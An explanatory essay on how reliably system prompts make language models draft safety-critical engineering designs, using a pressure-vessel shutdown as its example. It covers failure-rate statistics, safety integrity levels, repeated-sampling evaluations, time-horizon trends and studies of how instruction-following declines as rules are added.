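# How far system prompting can make language models reliable for designing safety-relevant systems

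## System prompts, safety functions and design faults

A large language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. Engineers now use such models to list the ways a plant could injure someone, grade those risks, write control software and size structures. They steer the model with written instructions, above all with a system prompt, which is placed before a conversation or task and is meant to govern everything the model then does. Careful prompting lowers the share of outputs that contain a dangerous fault, but the remaining share is too high for a design to go into service without checks outside the model, such as tests, simulations, mathematical proofs and review by engineers who are responsible for the result.

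### How a system prompt reaches the model

Microsoft's *System prompt engineering*, a guide for designers, describes a system prompt as natural-language instructions that can specify a model's role, tone and answer format, and what it should avoid. A system prompt for engineering work might instruct the model to draft control logic for pressure equipment, to state every assumption, and never to design a shutdown that resets itself.

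The model receives these instructions in the same sequence of text as the rest of the conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a library of open models, explains that a developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. A template joins them into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text a model works on, and adds marker tokens to show where each message begins and which role it belongs to. In one example, the system message asks for the style of a pirate and the user asks a question. The model receives both as a single text and continues it in pirate dialect. The system message normally comes first, although Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes how developers can add another partway through a session.

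Developers have to train a model to give the system message more weight than the rest of its input. *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), sets out the "instruction hierarchy", the policy that such training aims to teach. System messages rank first, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages and the output of tools. The model should start with all possible responses and work down the ranks, keeping only the responses that also satisfy the instructions at each rank. If no response would remain, it should ignore the instructions at that rank and move on to the next. Suppose the system prompt requires every shutdown to wait for a manual reset, and a user asks for a valve that reopens by itself. No response satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

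Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that people often compare this precedence to privilege in computing, although the precedence is "not directly programmed but learned". On an ordinary computer, the processor blocks any operation for which a program lacks the rights. A language model has only a trained tendency to respect the precedence, and it sometimes fails to do so. Even after Guo and colleagues trained one model to handle conflicts between instructions, its average robustness rose only from 84.1% to 94.1%. Much of this research also concerns users who are trying to get round the rules, whereas an engineer drafting shutdown logic wants the model to follow them. The more likely problem for the engineer is that the model obeys every instruction and still gets the engineering wrong.

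Prompting covers several techniques besides plain instruction. Few-shot prompting gives the model a few worked examples before the task; Anthropic advises developers to choose examples that are close to the real use and varied enough to cover edge cases. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model is told to write out its reasoning before it answers. This technique has partly moved into training. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company's rules once included advice to show work on hard calculations, and current models learn to do so without it. Rule-grounded prompting puts the exact decision rules of a standard into the prompt for the model to apply. With retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages, for example in a plant's own documents, and adds them to the prompt.

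All of these change only the text given to the model. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Mu and colleagues point out that developers can train a rule into the weights instead of writing it in the prompt. The model still only tends to follow the rule. A tool is a program the model can call, such as a calculator or a simulator. It can make the arithmetic exact, but the model's output still determines what is calculated and how the answer is used.

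An external check, by contrast, examines the finished output and can reject it regardless of how the model produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that systems built around a language model cannot perform dependably without such a check, because the model has huge numbers of individually rare defects and fine-tuning and prompt engineering will both miss some. Their two-page position paper gives a reason to expect that some faults will survive a good prompt, but it contains no measurements and does not estimate how many.

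### A pressure vessel and the stages of safety engineering

A steel vessel rated for 10 bar, roughly ten times atmospheric pressure, fills through an inlet valve and can burst if the pressure climbs too far. To prevent this, shutdown logic closes the valve when two of three pressure sensors read above 9 bar. It also closes the valve on loss of signal, and keeps it closed until someone resets it by hand. Engineers call this a safety function, an action that a system must perform to prevent harm.

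The features are ordinary good practice. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists two-out-of-three voting among sensors as a way to tolerate a faulty one. It recommends spring-return valves that move to the safe position when signal or power fails. It also advises against self-resetting shutdowns unless the designer can justify them.

Long before anyone writes the shutdown logic, a team carries out a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the system could cause harm. For the vessel, they would ask where the pressure comes from. If it comes from the supply line, closing the inlet stops the rise. If the vessel holds a reaction that gives off heat, the pressure can keep climbing after the valve closes, and the vessel could burst even though the shutdown logic worked as its designers intended. Course notes from Central Connecticut State University distinguish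 reliability, which means conforming to a specification, from safety, which means not causing damage, whether or not the system conforms.

Next, the team grades the risk by combining the severity of each possible harm with its probability. The result sets an integrity level, which is a standard's grade for how dependable the safety function must be (SIL in industry, ASIL in cars, PL in machinery). Higher levels require rarer failures and stricter methods. Sometimes the team can avoid the need for a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, gives the usual order of preference: inherently safe design first, then protective devices, then information for users. For example, a vessel strong enough for the full supply pressure would not need this shutdown logic to protect it from the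 supply.

The team then writes safety requirements, which together form a specification, the precise statement of what a design must do. Engineers check the design against it. The description of the vessel logic above is too incomplete to be a specification. It has no closing time, for instance. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, use the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds; a valve that takes 20 has failed, even though it closes. The description is also unclear about what should happen when only one of the three sensors goes dead. HSE's guidance allows for an alarm, a shutdown, or a vote that leaves out the faulty sensor. Read literally, "closes on loss of signal" means a shutdown at the first dead sensor, which protects the vessel best but interrupts production most often. If the designer leaves the dead sensor out instead, somebody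 has to decide whether the valve should close when one of the remaining two reads high or only when both do.

Engineers begin the design itself only after these stages, when they choose the sensors and the valve and write the logic. They then verify the design against the specification by testing, simulation or formal verification, which is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program or design meets its specification. Finally, they produce the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In practice, engineers return to earlier stages, since a test may reveal a hazard that the first analysis missed.

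A language model can draft material for each of these stages, and its drafts for the early ones deserve at least as much scrutiny as its code. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports HSE's analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, changes after commissioning of 20%, design and implementation of 15%, operation and maintenance of 15%, and installation and commissioning of 6%. The sample is small and old. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) carried the analysis over unchanged from a 1995 edition, though HSE maintains that the findings still apply. If the proportions are roughly right, a model that turned specifications into flawless code would still not address the most common primary cause of incidents. A system prompt also serves partly as a specification, so a requirement that its author forgot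 is likely to be missing from everything the model drafts under it.

### Random failures and systematic faults

A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time, as when a pressure sensor wears out. Engineers can estimate how often such failures happen and reduce their effect by adding redundant parts. Suppose each of the vessel's three sensors has a probability *p* of being stuck at a low reading when the pressure rises, and that the sensors fail independently. The vote goes wrong only if at least two are stuck, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 1 in 100, this is about 3 in 10,000.

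A systematic fault is a mistake built into a design that causes failure every time its triggering conditions occur. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related control systems, defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove it. Lundteigen and Rausand add that the mistake alone is not enough to cause a failure. It can go undiscovered for years until the triggering conditions occur.

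Many pressure transmitters send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a broken wire delivers zero. Suppose a model drafts logic that converts the currents from three transmitters to pressures and closes a vessel's valve when at least two exceed 9 bar. With healthy sensors, a test at 9.5 bar closes the valve. But the code converts a zero current into a very low pressure. If two of the three wires break, which one accident can cause if they share a cable, the logic will never count two high readings and the valve will stay open at any pressure. This is a silent failure, an output that runs or reads normally but gives an unsafe result.

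Spare parts protect against wear, but not against a mistake that every copy shares. A second controller running the same code would misread the broken wires at the same moment. This is a common-mode failure, in which supposedly independent designs or checks fail together for the same reason.

Once engineers adopt a language model's draft, any mistake in it becomes a fixed feature of the plant and fully meets the definition of a systematic fault, even though the same prompt can produce a sound design on one run and a faulty one on the next. This affects how to read the failure rates that researchers measure for different prompts. The residual failure rate is the share of outputs that still contain a dangerous fault under the best available prompt. Suppose it is 2 in 100, and the fault is the mishandled broken wire. If engineers equip a hundred vessels from a hundred separate drafts, they should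 expect about 98 with sound logic and two whose protection is missing every time two signals are lost. No vessel has a valve that fails on 2% of occasions. If they copy one draft to all hundred vessels, either all of them are sound or all of them have the fault.

This is also why safety standards rely so heavily on method. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, observes that nobody has described systematic failures with probabilistic models, because nobody knows how, and that such models do not work for some of these failures. Standards committees have instead compiled measures from experience: quality management, principles of safe design, safety analyses, verification and testing. Schäbe concedes that systematic failures can look random from outside, since their triggers often occur at random, and limits the argument to hardware. The same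 approach governs software, though. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, attention shifted from random hardware failures to systematic ones as programs took over safety functions. Engineers can use a measured error rate to tell which of two prompts is better, but not whether a particular draft is faulty.

### Designing a system and running inside one

The question of how far prompting helps with design concerns only language models that help draft a system, such as the vessel's shutdown logic, and have no part in running it. It does not cover models connected to the plant that control the valve using sensor readings, although people often discuss both uses under the heading of "AI in safety-critical systems".

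The technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted separates uses of AI by usage level. Level A covers AI inside the safety-related system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only during development, for example as an offline support tool. Levels C and D cover AI outside the safety function that has an indirect influence on it or none. The report further divides level B by whether the resulting function can make decisions automatically. The vessel's logic closes a valve without human involvement, so a model that drafted it seems to belong in the stricter half, B1. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, for a successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, keeps the separation between AI inside the system and AI used to develop it.

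Using a model to run a plant and using one to draft a design differ most in the time available for checking. A mistake by a model inside the plant acts on a valve at once, so a guard has to catch it as it happens. Under HSE's guidance, any learning system in direct control of a process counts as novel and needs a risk assessment. A drafted design is a document or a program, which engineers can test, prove or discard before anything enters the vessel. Bloomfield and Rushby write mainly about AI that runs inside systems, but their case for external checks applies at least as well to design, where there is more time to carry them out. However, a design mistake that the checks miss stays in the plant for years.

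How useful that extra time is depends on what the model produced. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its output and how observable that output is. Twenty lines of shutdown logic are easy to observe, since an engineer can simulate a broken wire and watch the valve. A list of three hundred hazards is much harder to observe, because the model may have left out an important hazard and nothing in the list would show the omission.

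## How rare failures must be and how many trials would show it

### Safety integrity levels and what they count

Engineers judge a safety function against its integrity level, and the four SILs of IEC 61508 come with numbers. A pressure shutdown may sit idle for years. For functions needed at most once a year, the standard therefore limits the probability of dangerous failure on demand, which for the vessel is the chance that the valve stays open when the pressure climbs. For functions needed more often, it limits dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland gives both sets of bands:

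| Level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs restates the upper limits as counts. For example, SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100 demands. A function running continuously at SIL 4's upper limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour would fail dangerously about once in 11,000 years.

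A language model's measured error rate can't be compared with the bands in this table. If a model puts a dangerous fault into 1 draft in 200, its rate of 0.5% falls numerically inside the SIL 2 band, but the band counts failures per demand on one installed function, which engineers calculate from the failure rates of parts that wear out. The model's rate counts drafts with a systematic fault, which IEC 61508 deals with through the rigour of the design process. A low error rate for the drafting model satisfies none of the requirements a function must meet to earn a SIL. According to the manufacturer ABB, these cover the function's hardware architecture, its failure figure and its "systematic capability", which includes the method by which engineers designed and implemented it.

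A rough calculation can still give the design team some idea of how rare faulty drafts should be. Suppose that each vessel in a large fleet has its own draft, and that every faulty draft leaves its vessel with no protection at all. The fleet's average probability of failure on demand then rises by the share of drafts that are faulty. To stay under the SIL 2 limit, fewer than 1 installed design in 100 could be faulty. For SIL 3, the limit is fewer than 1 in 1,000, and even that leaves no allowance for worn sensors. The calculation does not establish a SIL for any single vessel, but it suggests that the tolerable share of faulty designs is roughly 0.01% to 1%, depending on what is at stake.

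This target applies to designs as installed, after all checks. If a prompt leaves faults in 2% of drafts and later checks catch 95% of those, 0.1% of designs are still faulty when installed. The target also applies to each function separately, and a plant has many functions. If 50 functions are drafted independently at a fault rate of 1%, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 40%. At a fault rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%.

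### The rule of three

Engineers can measure the chance that one generated design contains a dangerous fault by fixing the model, the prompt and the settings, generating many designs, and examining each one. If every design has the same probability *p* of containing such a fault, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* designs has one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, use this formula to describe how failures stay hidden in small samples.

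Suppose that all *n* designs turn out clean. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so lucky a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a fault support a claim that the fault rate is below 1%, 3,000 support 0.1%, and 30,000 support 0.01%. After a single fault in *n* trials, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a team that finds one fault needs about 470 trials in total to claim a rate below 1%.

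Judging 30,000 designs takes far more work than generating them. If an engineer needs half an hour to decide whether a piece of shutdown logic is dangerous, 300 designs take 150 hours, 3,000 take 1,500 hours and 30,000 take 15,000 hours, or roughly eight years of full-time work. An automatic judge would save much of this time, but any faults it misses weaken the claim. When Broadwater and Broadwater compared their automatic judge with a human on 200 responses, it caught 76% of the failures the human had marked. If a judge catches a fraction *d* of faults, the chance of an apparently clean run becomes (1 − *pd*)ⁿ, and the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(*nd*). At 76%, 300 apparently clean designs support a bound of 1.3% instead of 1%. If a judge cannot recognise some type of fault, such as the mishandled broken wire, its results support no claim about that type, however many designs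 it passes.

The bound also holds only for tasks like those in the trial. A team that tests a prompt on 300 simple storage vessels has learned very little about reactors that give off heat. Repeating a few tasks many times does not solve this. If the 300 trials are ten tasks run thirty times each, and the model either always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeats add no information. The team then has effectively run ten trials, which give an upper bound of 26%.

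### Failures that a few samples miss

Published tests of language models often run each prompt only once or a few times. Broadwater and Broadwater measured how many failures this can miss. They ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse, five times each in one experiment and 150 times each in another. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 4,923 prompts produced no failure in the five-run experiment, but 790 of those (16%) failed at least once in the 150-run experiment. The overall share of unsafe responses was nearly the same in both, at 7.50% and 7.54%. A second small model, Gemma 3n E4B, had an unsafe rate of 0.63% in both experiments, yet 214 of the 5,610 prompts with no failure in five runs failed at least once in the longer experiment.

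Five runs per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but not to tell which prompts were safe. A prompt that fails 2% of the time will pass all five runs about nine times in ten. An engineering team cannot conclude from a low overall rate that it can rely on the model for a particular task, such as shutdown logic with three wired sensors.

Broadwater and Broadwater also found a way to choose which prompts to run more times. They trained a classifier on the first five results and the wording of the prompts, then used it to rank the apparently clean prompts by how likely they were to fail. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the hidden failures, two and a half times as many as a random tenth would have. A team could similarly concentrate its sampling on tasks that resemble those the model has already failed. But about three quarters of Qwen's hidden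 failures lay outside the top tenth, so the ranking can help find failures but doesn't justify treating the lower-ranked prompts as reliable.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token, does not necessarily prevent failures. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that Gemma failed in 5.5% of responses at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In a comparison of four models, one model's failure rate instead fell as the temperature rose, from about 8% at zero to about 3% at 0.8. All four models still failed sometimes at temperature zero, although they had scored well when Broadwater ran each prompt only three times.

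Broadwater's results also depended heavily on what counted as a failure. Gemma's rate was 5.4% when only harmful responses counted and 19.5% when failing to refuse counted too. A team measuring faults in designs similarly has to decide beforehand whether a missing closing time is a dangerous fault or merely an incomplete specification, or the rate will depend on who counts the faults.

These experiments tested refusals by small or older models, so none of their percentages carries over to pressure vessels. They are also not three independent confirmations, because *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) describes the same method and repeats the calibration figures. The statistics of small samples still apply. Broadwater suggests that estimates stabilize after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, which may be enough for failure rates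 of several per cent. That is far too few for the targets above, since 50 runs without a failure still leave an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate.

### The limits of testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can confirm only failure rates well above those the strictest safety targets allow. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, considers a program that has run for *t* hours without failing. If an observer knows nothing else about the program and treats every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it runs a further *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). This is one half when *s* equals *t*, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for a thousand more. The observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to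 expect a billion more with the same probability.

Butler and Finelli did the corresponding calculation for aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show by testing that software has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, engineers would have to run one copy for over a million years, or 10,000 copies for more than a century. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that combining several versions from separate teams doesn't reduce the testing required. The versions' failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating that independence takes as much testing as before.

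Neither argument rules out testing for modest targets. Running 3,000 trials is practical, and so is running 30,000 if they are automated. But according to the 1993 papers, testing alone cannot show a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

Later work has looked for ways to add other evidence. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions*, observed that a program may have no faults. If engineers are justifiably 99% confident of this, the program has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long it runs. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, applied the idea to a complex system with a simple backup. If the main system fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of containing any fault, the probability that both fail on a given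 demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The two figures can be multiplied because the second is the probability that the backup has a fault, not how often it fails. In both cases, the confidence must come from something other than watching the system run, such as a proof, which covers every input.

These replies suggest using a model's measured fault rate as the starting point for judging a single draft. Suppose 2% of drafts are faulty, and a typical faulty draft fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If a draft passes 3,000 simulated demands, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is faulty falls from 2% to about 0.1%. But if the fault appears only when two wires break, and every simulated demand has all the wires intact, the chance stays at 2% because none of the tests could have triggered the fault.

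### How often human designers err

A fair objection is that human engineers also make mistakes, and no one has asked them to produce 3,000 designs without a dangerous fault. If a model with a good prompt made fewer dangerous errors than the engineers it assists, insisting on near-perfection would leave plants less safe.

The available human figures support the first half of this argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, refers to research on human reliability suggesting that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. At one failure in 200, an engineer who copies a hundred values into a configuration has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong.

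A classic experiment gives a higher figure for whole designs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes 27 programs, each written by a different student to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million more. Six never failed on the million. The other 21, or 78%, contained at least one fault, though 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. The students worked without the reviews and analyses that a safety standard requires, so the 78% is a better comparison for a language model's raw draft than for finished safety software.

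On this evidence, a model with a residual failure rate of a few per cent would not be unusually bad at first drafts, and could be better than many people. That is a good reason to let models draft, but not to drop the checks, because industry never relied on unchecked human drafts either. The standards require review and testing because engineers make mistakes. None of these studies gives professional engineers and a current model the same safety design tasks and counts the dangerous faults each produces, which is the comparison needed to support the objection.

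Broadwater estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate. If a model lets a firm produce ten times as many designs, the number of faulty ones rises unless the failure rate falls at least tenfold. Different engineers make partly different mistakes, but one popular model can put the same mistake into the work of many firms and may miss it when asked to check.

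### Time horizons and the pace of improvement

A stronger objection is that models are improving so quickly that any fault rate measured today will soon be out of date. The usual evidence is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

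A model that succeeds half the time is far from what safety work needs, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate goes up. METR's analysis from March gives Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. METR assumes that success declines along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, so that the horizon for any success rate *p* is

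*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. With an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, β comes to about 0.6. The formula then puts the 99% horizon at some 20 seconds and the 99.9% horizon at less than half a second.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result, so the extrapolated figures are very uncertain. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be easy, and the standard curve fits those failures badly. Other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizon by up to a factor of two. METR also tried a curve that caps every model's success rate at 99.5%, however short the task. This curve has no 99.9% horizon, yet it predicted unseen results about as well as the standard one. For safety work, the more important question is whether models are very reliable on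 very short tasks or have a small failure rate that persists however short the task, and METR's data are not enough to settle it.

If there is no such ceiling, the objection is strong. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If a 99% horizon of 20 seconds doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach an hour, long enough to draft some shutdown logic, in a little over two years. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises steadily with longer tasks. Progress could thus be quick up to half an hour and slower afterwards. The trend itself seems more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human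 completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Even an accurate horizon would not be a fault rate for designs. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria that a program can score, and finds that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Its scoring counts every unfinished task as a failure, whereas a safety engineer worries most about a finished design that looks right but contains a mistake. The average also hides differences between tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied only on the rest. Repeating a task in that last group would expose the problem because the results would differ between runs, but where the model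 always fails, only a check that recognises the mistake will reveal it.

Figures from real workplaces are lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, covers OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of coding agents inside the company. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from benchmark scores for the best models of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, and Naam's ratio falls to 33 when the models are matched. Naam also discusses the objection that some of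 the internal tasks may have been impossible.

Models do worst at work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. Drafting twenty lines of shutdown logic resembles the checkable tasks on which models are improving fastest, but identifying a plant's hazards is more like designing an evaluation, so the trend in time horizons is a less reliable guide to how well models will do it.

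### Measuring again after a change

Because models improve quickly, a measured failure rate also goes out of date quickly. It applies to one model with one prompt and one set of settings, and changing any of them may change the rate. METR's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6, shows how much a single update can change the results. Of six public tasks that the older model had not fully mastered, the newer one went from never succeeding to always succeeding on one, improved on four, and still failed every time on the last. An update that raises the average success rate can still introduce faults on tasks the old model handled well. Editing a system prompt carries the same risk, since a rule added to prevent one fault can affect parts of the design that nobody meant to change.

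Strictly, a team that has used 3,000 clean designs to show a failure rate below 0.1% has to repeat the trial whenever the model or the prompt changes. At half an hour per design, the review would take one engineer about nine months, in which time the task horizons METR measures would have grown roughly fivefold. A smaller trial can catch a serious deterioration. If an update pushed the failure rate up to 2%, 300 fresh designs would almost certainly include a faulty one. A trial of that size would be much less informative about a rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, because it would find at least one fault 78% of the time after the rise and 26% of the time without it. The team could instead keep the model, prompt and settings fixed for the length of a project. The evidence then stays valid as long as the supplier keeps the old version available, but the team misses any improvements released in the meantime.

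## Writing the system prompt and how many of its rules a model keeps

### Twelve rules for the vessel

An engineer who wants a model to draft the vessel's shutdown logic might write a system prompt like this:

1. Close the inlet valve when at least two of the three sensors read above 9 bar.
2. Treat a current below 3.6 milliamps as a lost signal.
3. Count each lost signal as a vote to close the valve.
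4. Raise an alarm whenever a signal is lost.
5. Close the valve by removing power from its actuator.
6. Send the closing command within half a second of the second vote.
7. Keep the valve closed until someone resets it by hand.
8. Never accept a reset while two votes to close remain.
9. Never include a bypass of the shutdown.
10. Give the unit of every pressure, current and time.
11. List every assumption.
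12. Add no function that the specification does not request.

Under rule 3, if one sensor goes dead, the valve closes as soon as either of the other two reads high. A draft that breaks rule 2 or rule 8 is dangerous even if it keeps all the others, so the engineer needs to know how often a draft keeps all twelve. Even then the design can be unsafe, for instance if the vessel holds a reaction that continues after the inlet closes.

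If a system prompt has twelve rules and a model keeps each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, it keeps all twelve with probability *q*¹². If *q* is 98%, the model keeps all twelve in about 78% of drafts, so more than one draft in five breaks at least one rule. If *q* is 99.9%, it keeps all twelve in about 99% of drafts. For fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 to break any rule, the model can break each rule in at most about 1 draft in 12,000.

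These figures assume that rules fail independently. At 98% per rule, all twelve would hold 76% of the time if no draft ever broke more than one rule, and 98% of the time if the same drafts broke every rule. Dependence between failures can therefore raise the result well above the product but lower it only slightly. A bigger weakness of the formula is that it treats *q* as fixed, when in experiments it falls as the prompt gets longer.

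### Tests with up to twelve rules at once

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to twelve rules at a time. A program drew the rules from 36 types and discarded combinations that no text could satisfy. One request was for a short essay on renewable energy that never used the letter "e", had three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contained no word longer than eight letters and included three given words.

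Programs also made all 369,753 checks of whether a model had kept a rule. A model used as the judge could have inflated the results. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier test by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions per prompt. In that test, a judge model passed 66% of answers as fully compliant, while a program passed 21%.

With *k* rules in the prompt, the average share of rules that Vasileva's models kept closely fits

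72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

Each added rule thus lowers the chance that a model keeps any given rule by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to results from prompts with one to eight rules, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve rules with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. With eight rules in the prompt, the models kept each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

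Failures on different types of rules were nearly independent. Across 601 pairs of rule types, the average correlation was 0.07, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two always fail together. Correlations were strongest between rules that depended on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences broke every rule about sentence count. In the vessel's logic, misreading the currents could similarly break the first four rules together.

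The product rule does not work on Vasileva's pooled averages, however. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%, probably because the averages mix strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. To use the product rule, an engineer needs the rates for one model on the rules in question.

GPT-5.5, the strongest of the 15 models, kept every rule in more than half of its answers when given up to six rules, but in less than half when given seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six rules, and 12 models did so at three or fewer. Compliance fell fastest for rules that needed attention throughout the answer, such as an exact word count, and held up well for rules that needed one decision, such as including a given word. By analogy, a model may be more likely to miss a unit somewhere in a long program than to leave out the list of assumptions,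 though Vasileva did not test tasks like these.

Vasileva then tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling models to plan before writing brought no consistent gain. Asking them to check and revise their own answers let GPT-5.5 handle one more rule before falling below half, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's share of fully correct answers by 11.5 points and did nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus. Generating five answers and accepting any that kept every rule let models handle one or two more rules, about two-fifths of the gain expected from five independent attempts, because a model tended to repeat the same failure. Retries also need something outside the model that can recognise a correct answer. Raising the limit on output length helped some models more, because their reasoning had used up the space for the answer.

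The rules in this experiment are artificial. Vasileva chose only types that a program can check, which left out factual accuracy and most questions of meaning. Avoiding the letter "e" goes against nearly everything a model has learned about English, whereas holding a valve closed until a manual reset is ordinary engineering. The rates may therefore not apply to shutdown logic, and the 41% is not a forecast for the vessel. The general decline is better established because it also appears with other kinds of rules.

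### Ten to 160 rules

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules concerned structure, such as the number of paragraphs, and the rest required or prohibited particular words. The table gives the share of essays that kept every rule for two of the models. The last column is the rate per rule that would produce Claude Sonnet 5's results if its failures were independent.

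| Rules in the prompt | Gemini Flash, all kept | Claude Sonnet 5, all kept | Claude Sonnet 5, implied rate per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 83% | 75% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 31% | 24% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 2% | 0% | – |

A longer list therefore gives the model more rules to break and makes it keep each one less reliably. The implied rate at which the model kept each rule fell even though the rules became easier on average. The harder structural rules made up half of the shortest list but only a sixteenth of the 80-rule list.

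Sonnet 5 kept all ten of Eliav's rules far more often than GPT-5.5 kept seven of Vasileva's. The difficulty of the rules evidently matters at least as much as their number, which is another reason not to adopt a fixed limit such as "six rules" from either study. Kutomanov tried to measure a limit using rules that each replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle 37 or 38 of these rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. But if each of 37 rules applied once and the model kept each one 95% of the time, it would keep all of them only about 15% of the time.

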